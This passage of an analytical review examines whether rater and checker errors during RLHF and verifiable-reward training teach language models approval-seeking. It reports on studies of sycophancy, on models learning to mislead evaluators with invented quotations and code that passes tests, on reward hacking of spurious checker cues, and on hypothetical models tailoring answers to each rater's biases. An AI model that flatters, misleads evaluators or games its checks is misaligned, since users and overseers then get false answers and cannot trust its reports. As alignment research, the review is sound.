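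Other studies find that AI judges exaggerate human preferences or show preferences that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Dedicated reward models were close to people on flattery, but disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it. That slight preference may have been enough to teach a reward model to favor jargon. These figures measure bias rather than mistakes about truth, because a flattering or wordy answer can still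 be true.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user offered no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models ranked the suggested answer above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. This is close to a direct measurement of exploitable episodes, because the cue, the user's suggestion, is in the prompt.

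Reward models also favor confidence. When Fein and colleagues put an admission of uncertainty before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. An older reward model favored long answers, as earlier research would suggest. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, seem to have overcorrected. They penalize length and sometimes rank a concise wrong answer above a longer right one.

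Developers also have AI judges score answers against written criteria, and the wording of those criteria can favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor agreement. They trained one small model with criteria that emphasized these values and another with criteria that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, especially since the team had picked the values to produce it, and randomly picked values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

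### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, much of the reward now comes from software that compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such rewards, including rewards from AI graders. The direction of error varies considerably in the figures it reports.

| Checker and task | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
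|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak AI judge, medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak AI judge, science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| One mathematics reward model, deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they rejected 14% of correct mathematical answers on average. These errors slow learning and can teach a model to prefer certain formats, but they don't reward wrong answers.

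Tests for computer programs tend to err the other way, accepting incorrect programs because they check only some of what a program should do. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of AI-written fixes for real software problems were incorrect among those that passed the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that, of 100 inspected fixes that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones, 47% contained logic errors and 35% were incomplete. In 53 of 500 tasks, the stricter tests wrongly required details specific to the reference solution.

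The 11.0% is a share of the fixes that passed, while the table's middle column gives a share of the wrong answers. The two can differ greatly, depending on how often the model in training is right. If it answers 80% of problems correctly and the language model in the table's second row is the checker, then out of 1,000 answers the checker passes about 670 right ones and 67 wrong ones, so 9% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the model in training is right only 20% of the time, the same checker passes about 168 right answers and 269 wrong ones, so 62% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Mistaken rewards are therefore likely to be concentrated in the hardest tasks.

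### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and later withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI later concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift in the model's behavior. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

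The checks before release didn't stop the update. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on whether users liked the answers. The rollout finished on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear enough for OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions.

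The episode is good evidence that ratings from ordinary users can favor agreement strongly enough to matter in a product used by millions. We can't estimate an error rate from it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How training changes the error rate

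A rater's error rate depends on the answers as well as on the rater. Suppose a rater catches 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of subtle ones. If 80 of every 100 wrong answers have obvious flaws, the rater passes 24 of the 100. Training penalizes the flaws the rater catches, so a growing share of the wrong answers have subtle flaws. When that share reaches 80%, the rater passes 66 of every 100 wrong answers, even though the rater still catches the same percentage of each kind of flaw.

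Wen and colleagues studied this with human raters. They trained models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for their choice, or to write programs. For the reading task, one reward model imitated human judgments of such arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

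| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the trained models' answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The models had learned to support wrong options with invented quotations and statistics, and to write tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. Models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

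Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The answering model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, so it could increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing. When the critics reran the general reading setting with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

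The critics didn't repeat the human study and reran only one of the three settings. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that many training systems shorten text and that real raters can't check long articles either. The second point is a reasonable defense of using a poorly informed reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. The reading results are best taken as showing what happens when the truth is unavailable. The programming result holds up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

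Studies of AI graders have found the same tendency. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had AI systems check answers from models of different strength. Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and their remaining mistakes were harder to catch. The share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models got stronger, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi cite. Nobody had trained those models against the checker, so greater ability alone was enough to produce the drop. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training run in which a weak AI judge graded medical answers. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend.

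As a model improves, raters can miss a larger share of its errors and still reward fewer wrong answers, because the model makes fewer errors. If a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and its rater catches 68% of those errors, about 19% of all its answers are wrong and rewarded. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and its rater catches only 17% of those errors, the figure is about 8%.

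## Do random rating errors cancel out?

The effect of rater errors on training depends on whether anything in the question or the answer predicts them, as well as how often they occur. With the same 5% error rate, an approval-seeking model may gain 50 points in 1,000 episodes, as in the earlier example, or gain nothing.

### Flips that ignore the answer

Suppose a rater passes or fails each answer, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and chance reverses each verdict with probability *e*, whatever the question or answer. A right answer then earns 1 − *e* on average. A wrong answer passes only when chance reverses its verdict, so it earns *e*. The expected gap between them is

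$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

Random flips shrink the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers, but right answers still earn more as long as the flip rate *e* is below one half. Policy-gradient updates follow the expected reward on average, so training moves the model toward right answers. At one half the ratings carry no information, and above that they favor wrong answers.

Random mistakes weaken the signal. In the antibiotics example, each rated pair of answers moved the log-odds of the falsehood by 0.1, so with random mistakes the log-odds fall by an average of 0.1 × (1 − 2*e*) per pair. The last column of the table gives the average number of pairs needed to reduce the falsehood from 20% of answers to 1%.

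| Flip probability | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 53 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 321 |

Luck also matters more when the signal is weak. At a flip probability of 0.45, the falsehood still has about a 4% chance of being at least as common after 321 pairs as it was at the start.

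More training can't always make up for the lost signal. If developers penalize drift from the starting model, the penalty balances a weak signal sooner. Under the standard form of the penalty, the odds of the falsehood settle at their starting value multiplied by exp(−(1 − 2*e*)/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With an illustrative β of 0.25, the falsehood would settle at about 0.5% of answers without flips, 0.7% at *e* = 0.05, 2.2% at 0.2 and 14% at 0.45.

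Random rating errors don't favor approval-seeking. Suppose chance reverses 5% of the verdicts in 1,000 episodes. An honest model scores 950 points on average, the same as it did with 50 exploitable episodes. An approval-seeker would gain by lying in the episodes where the verdict will flip, but it can't tell which ones those are. The right answer has a 95% chance of passing in every episode, so the approval-seeker gives the right answer and also averages 950. If it lied in 50 random episodes, it would lose 45 points on average.

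When a rater mistakenly approves a falsehood, training strengthens whatever produced it, which could be an inclination to please. But at this error rate, raters correctly reject 19 of every 20 falsehoods that inclination produces, so over a long run of ratings, training pushes the model away from approval-seeking.

This averaging requires new, independent errors. If a reward model has learned from only a few comparisons on some subject, two or three mistaken clicks may cause it to score a falsehood above the truth. The raters' random errors then become a systematic error, repeated in every episode the reward model scores. The language model can learn to predict that error.

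### Passing wrong answers and failing right ones

Raters and automatic checkers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a checker passes a fraction *a* of wrong answers and fails a fraction *b* of right ones, right answers earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong answers earn *a*. The expected gap is

$$J = 1 - a - b,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is positive whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Of the two checkers compared earlier on the same mathematics problems, the language model has a *J* of about 0.5 and the fixed rules about 0.9, so both would push a model toward right answers if their errors were random.

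A checker can be right most of the time and still have a negative *J*. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and its checker passes 90% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The checker is right 81.5% of the time, but *J* is −0.05, so training favors wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and measures how far each one's reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version of their analysis, the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes as

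$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive when the model sometimes gives each kind of answer, so the sign of *J* alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They reversed the automatic tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

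| Wrong programs passed | Right programs failed | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose in every setting where *J* was positive, barely changed when *J* was zero, and fell almost to zero when *J* was −0.1. At the same *J*, passing wrong programs did more damage than failing right ones. This matters for approval-seeking because a rater who prefers a pleasing falsehood is passing a wrong answer.

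The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, so every run with a positive *J* would eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment couldn't confirm this because training stopped after two passes through the problems. Rad and colleagues also show that the prediction fails once developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the final accuracy then depends on *J*, as in the antibiotics calculation.

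### Averages that hide a reversal

Error rates can also differ between topics. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are on subjects where 2% of the verdicts are wrong by chance, and the other 50 are on a subject where most raters share a misconception and 90% of the verdicts are wrong. The average error rate is only 6.4%, which gives a large overall gap of 0.87, but the gap is 0.96 on the ordinary subjects and −0.80 on the misunderstood one. An honest model earns 936 on average, while a model that recognizes the misunderstood subject and gives the false answer most raters believe earns 976.

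In general, if topic *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the episodes and has error rate *e*ₖ, a model that can recognize the topics gains

$$\sum_{k:\,e_k > 1/2} w_k\,(2e_k - 1)$$

per episode over an honest one. Only topics with an error rate above one half contribute. If raters make mistakes on 30% of medical questions and 2% of everything else, the errors follow a pattern, but a model that knows only the topic still does best by answering every medical question correctly. The pattern slows learning about medicine without rewarding lies.

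A topic with a 30% error rate can still contain narrower cases where raters are usually wrong, such as questions in which the user has already stated a mistaken belief. A model that can use finer cues has more chances to find such cases. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the user's wrong suggestion was one of these cues, and it reversed the worst reward model's ranking more than half the time.

Rating errors can cluster by difficulty, as they can by topic. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. It passed the other 51% of correct answers to the hardest quarter, so *J* would be negative there if it passed more than 51% of the wrong answers.

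The cue can also be in the answer itself. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors in either direction, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. They then made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and their accuracy levelled off at a lower level. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

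Such a collapse could happen even when few answers contained the word at the start, so the checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of it. In another of the team's experiments, learning stalled when the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth, above or below. Accepting near misses on only one side produced fewer errors at the start but worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

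### How much noise models have tolerated

Several teams have trained models with high rates of random error in the rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all of the model's answers to randomly chosen questions. With correct rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, it reached 72.02%. At 50%, training failed, as the formula predicts.

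Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed with just 30% of questions reversed, although a gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before training. They also found that Qwen could reach 70.21% accuracy when they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer, although its accuracy later fell as it kept reconsidering until it ran out of space. Part of the tolerance in the main experiment may therefore come from skills the model already had, which almost any reward could bring out.

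How the errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. With correct test results, the model scored 89.0%. Reversing the results for a whole group of answers lowered the score by less than one percentage point at rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%. These are averages over a few runs scored on 90 problems, and given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

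Reversing the results for individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when the team reversed whole groups at the same rate and 90.0% without noise. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, which helps explain the difference. Reversing a whole group makes every above-average answer below average by the same amount, and vice versa, so the average update is exactly 1 − 2*e* times the correct one, where *e* is the share of groups reversed. If all the answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves them tied, and the model learns nothing from them, just as it would without the error. Reversing only one result breaks the tie and heavily penalizes a correct answer.

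Lv and colleagues expected errors on individual answers to have little effect on final performance, but the programming results suggest otherwise. These errors are the closer match to random rater error, because a human rater who presses the wrong key gets one judgment wrong.

Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging study, in which independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting, both of which make it harder for a model to recover from a weak signal.

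*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that some claims that training tolerates wrong labels relied on a dataset that was supposedly 100% wrong but contained correct labels. After Zhu and Kang rechecked the data, a model trained on truly wrong labels performed 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct labels. Real mistakes by human annotators also lowered accuracy by 5–12% on the task of turning questions into database queries.

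These findings are compatible. Gupta and Joshi explain that training tolerated errors when they were random reversals, whereas the wrong mathematics labels came from the model's own common errors. If an answer key contains a mistake the model already tends to make, training will repeatedly reward that mistake.

The formula for the gap applies to any model, but the tolerance figures may not. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The tolerance figures also measure lost accuracy, which can occur without any change in approval-seeking.

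### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and decided each reward by a simulated coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct and 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. The gain from random rewards is surprising because, when chance reverses half of all verdicts, the expected gap in reward between right and wrong answers is zero, so a model should have nothing to learn.

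Shao and colleagues propose that the coin-toss result comes from clipping, the limit on changes to an answer's probability mentioned earlier. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally on average, but clipping limits one direction more than the other, so the net effect favors answers the model was already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. When they turned clipping off, accuracy went up in some runs and down in others, apparently by chance.

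Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* offers another explanation for Qwen's gains, that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen on a 2025 mathematics competition written after its training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

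*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account of clipping, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's answers are and carry little information about which answers are good. The dispute is unresolved, but the experiments show that random rewards can change a model's behavior a great deal.

If clipping strengthens existing habits, very noisy ratings could make a model that already tended to flatter more flattering, and an honest model more consistently honest. Neither change would depend on the model learning what its raters like, so this mechanism doesn't particularly support the claim that errors teach approval-seeking.

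### Whether more raters help

Asking several people to rate each answer reduces random error quickly. If seven raters each make mistakes 20% of the time, independently of each other, their majority is wrong only 3.3% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of being wrong on some kind of question, the majority is wrong 71% of the time. Voting lowers an error rate that is below 50% and raises one that is above it, so answers that match a misconception most raters share earn reward more reliably.

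Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, observed this when students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. People tend to overlook things that are rare, and when only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. Voting helped, as expected, in the conditions where individuals were usually right.

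The students had the same task and knew how rare the cancerous cells were, which biased all of them in the same direction. In a field experiment on a commercial labeling platform, Epping and colleagues reduced such misses by including more cancerous cells in the practice images on which workers received feedback. The design of a rating task can therefore create or reduce errors that adding raters would not remove. Raters who judge chatbot answers also share instructions, time limits and interfaces, but a bias in spotting rare cells differs from a preference for agreeable answers.

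AI raters also make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined verdicts of nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Better ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between that panel and nine independent judges.

A more ambitious proposal is to recruit raters with different biases, so that a model would learn to ignore each rater's particular errors and be honest. Cotra considers this idea in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, which accompany her 2022 report about the imagined model Alex. She grants that it could help, because Alex may often behave less manipulatively if it can't tell whether a liberal or a conservative will rate its answer. But she expects Alex to look for clues about the rater's knowledge, politics and biases, and to adapt its answers accordingly.

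Suppose half of the raters hold a misconception and prefer the matching falsehood 90% of the time, while the other half prefer the truth 95% of the time. A model that can't tell which group a rater belongs to does best by telling the truth, which wins 52.5% of the time. A model that can tell wins 92.5% of the time by giving each group the answer it prefers. In this example, having varied raters favors honesty only if the model can't tell them apart. That is difficult to ensure when the rater also wrote the prompt, as in Chatbot Arena, because the question may reveal what the person believes.

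Cotra adds that some tactics, like flattery, need no such clues because they work on nearly everyone. Later tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues support this better for AI judges than for people, who showed no clear preference for flattery. Cotra also points to misbehavior that no rater is likely to investigate closely enough to catch, which would work whatever the rater's opinions.

She also worries that variety could make matters worse. With a narrow set of tasks and raters, a model might do well by following simple habits, and developers could perhaps make honesty one of them. With many unusual situations, working out what will earn the most reward in each case may work better than any fixed habit. Like Mallen's point about patchworks of habits, this matters only if real training is varied enough.

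## Do models learn their supervisors' systematic mistakes?

Random errors mostly slow training down, but the argument about approval-seeking rests on systematic ones. A well-known result about neural networks seems to suggest that systematic errors also do little harm. Zack Davis discusses it in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between two invented characters. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that raters will make mistakes and that training therefore pushes a model toward playing the training game. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible "as philosophy", but notes that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't also cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".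 She says she doesn't know whether to trust the experiment or the thought experiment.

### Reading digits from mostly wrong labels

Simplicia's evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, a 2017 paper by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues. They took correctly labeled images and added many more copies with random labels. With 100 random labels per correct one, their best network still recognized 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. With 10 random labels per correct one, another network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

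These ratios sound more extreme than they are, because a random label is right one time in ten. If a digit gets 100 random labels and one correct one, about 11 of the 101 labels are right and about 10 go to each of the nine wrong digits. Wrong labels outnumber right ones by about 90 to 11, but the right digit is still the most common label. Davis originally wrote of twenty "wrong" labels for every correct one and changed the word to "noisy" after a reader objected. With ten digits, the right label can't be the most common if wrong labels outnumber it by more than nine to one.

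Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the updates from random labels roughly cancel, while those from the small surplus of correct labels add up. Training with more noise requires more data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

The team also tried biased noise, which is closer to the rater errors in dispute. They kept 20 noisy labels for each correct one but skewed the noisy labels toward particular wrong digits, such as the ones a network most easily confuses with the right one. They increased the bias in steps, from none to the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy hardly changed over most of that range and dropped only near the end.

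The experiment stopped at the tie, so a wrong label was never more common than the correct one. The bias also depended only on which digit the image showed. A badly written 4 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one, so the network could not learn which particular images were mislabeled.

### What Turner and Wentworth made of it

In the discussion below the dialogue, John Wentworth offered Yudkowsky's item 20 as the standard reply to Simplicia. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought the digit experiment counted against item 20. He argued that giving a digit the same wrong label often, but not most of the time, is a compactly describable error. If such errors were as harmful as Yudkowsky suggests, accuracy should drop noticeably as they become more frequent, and it didn't. Turner concluded that the problem isn't an "obvious lethality", but later clarified that he still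 expects labeling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong.

Wentworth replied that in the experiment the correct label was always at least as common as any other, whereas item 20 is about cases where raters most often choose the wrong one. He read the paper's graph as showing accuracy near 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than a wrong one, but only about 50% when the two were equally common, as one would expect of a network choosing between them.

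He also explained why the curve would stay flat for so long. Suppose labelers label 20% of the 1s as 7s. The network learns to give "7" a probability of about 20% for each 1. It has learned the labelers' error rate, but the test counts only its most probable answer, which is still "1". Once "7" becomes the more common label for 1s, the network gets almost every 1 wrong. Wentworth added that the experiment shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

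According to one reply, accuracy in some of the graphs fell well before any tie, which this explanation doesn't predict. The early drop was probably due to a shortage of data, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels once they had enough data.

Wentworth is right about what the experiment tested, and his explanation also applies to reward models. If 80% of raters prefer a true answer to a false one, a standard reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the true answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and if 80% prefer the false answer, it will score that one higher by the same amount. The ranking reverses at an error rate of one half, as it does for noise in reinforcement learning. A correct digit label can win with 11% of the votes because the errors can be split among nine wrong labels, but a comparison between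 two answers has only one wrong choice, so the correct answer needs more than half. We therefore can't infer much from the high ratios in the digit experiment about how much error preference data can contain.

Turner's point survives in a narrower form, for biases that mislead raters less than half the time in every recognizable kind of case.

Another commenter used decks of cards to show why the kind of case matters. Deck A contains only 0s and deck B only 1s. Someone exchanges cards until a third of deck A consists of 1s and a third of deck B of 0s, then shuffles each deck. The best strategy for predicting the next card in deck A is to always say 0, and a predictor that learned this would make no mistakes on the original deck. But suppose the cards in deck A repeat in the order 0, 0, 1. A predictor can now be right every time by saying 1 for every third card, and on the original deck it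 would be wrong a third of the time. (The commenter's order was 1, 1, 0, which also puts the wrong cards in the majority, but the pattern does harm even when they are a minority.)

Both versions have the same average error rate, but in the ordered deck the wrong card always comes third, which makes it recognizable, like the misunderstood subject in the earlier example. The commenter had in mind a model that writes code for reviewers who miss certain vulnerabilities. If they miss the same kinds each time, the model can learn to avoid only the vulnerabilities they notice, so its code may still be insecure.

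### A strong student with a weak supervisor

Turner's other evidence was weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Wentworth also liked the design, because researchers can check the stronger model against answers that are better than the labels it learned from. A test that uses human ratings as the standard can't reveal mistakes the raters share.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling, and then measured how much of the difference the weak labels had recovered:

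$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that ignored every mistake would score 1. The students were models related to GPT-4. They nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
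|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The worst results came on the reward-model task, the one closest to RLHF. But the labels for that task came from a small model, so the result doesn't directly measure how well reward models overcome human mistakes.

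Wentworth used the paper's graphs to estimate how much of the students' error was copied from their supervisors. On the language tasks, he took the supervisor to be right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of the supervisor's right answers, so it got the
other 10% wrong, or 6% of all questions. For the supervisor's wrong answers, he used a middling agreement rate of 70%, which made the student wrong on another 28% of all questions. He therefore attributed 28 of the student's roughly 34 percentage points of error to learning the supervisor's mistakes.

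Wentworth's inputs fit what Burns and colleagues write. His inputs imply that the student agreed with its supervisor on 82% of questions, and Burns and colleagues report that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On a subset of the language tasks, models trained on correct answers averaged 82% accuracy. If that is the ceiling, Wentworth's student would recover 27% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, close to the roughly 25% they report for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

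Attributing these errors to the weak labels is harder to defend. As another commenter pointed out, it assumes that a student trained on perfect labels would have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models, and related models tend to make similar mistakes whatever their labels. If the ceiling is 82%, the student would have been wrong on 18% of questions anyway, so the weak labels account for about 16 points of its error rate rather than 28, which is still nearly half of its errors.

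Turner replied that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues did find that larger students agreed with the supervisor less often, especially on questions it had answered wrongly. This surprised them, because they had trained the students to imitate the supervisor's labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Larger students may have agreed less partly because they knew more of the answers.

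But the larger students seem to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on the preference task. One commenter expected that careful stopping could keep performance from getting worse as students grow, at least on typical tasks, but that performance would level off because training would have to stop so early.

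### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Turner and Wentworth were arguing about only one kind of mistake, those that small language models make. Burns and colleagues also ran experiments that varied the mistakes, and these come closer to settling the question.

In one experiment, the researchers built supervisors from a subset of the features available to the student, so that the student could in principle reproduce every error. The student ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When they replaced the errors with the same number of random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random flips to one supervisor's learnable errors, the student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, in effect filtering out the random errors and keeping the systematic ones.

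A second experiment corrupted correct labels in different patterns, always at the same overall rate. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When labels were flipped at random, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions had raised the share to about 0.8 on the original questions, but to only 0.046 when the prompt included the verdict. The added sentence resembles the cue that reversed reward models' rankings, in which a user suggested a wrong answer. A student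 that knows enough to correct its supervisor can still learn to repeat the supervisor's opinion when the prompt states it.

Human raters may be easier to copy than a small language model. In pretraining, a model gets a lot of practice at predicting what people write and believe, and very little at predicting the outputs of a small model like GPT-2. Burns and colleagues list this as an important difference between their experiments and human supervision of stronger models, and say it may have made their results look too good. They also note that the pretraining text probably contained material similar to many of the test questions, which would have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

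### Weak-to-strong training since 2023

Later work has mostly turned the 2023 observations into theory. A 2025 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, builds on an inequality from earlier research:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

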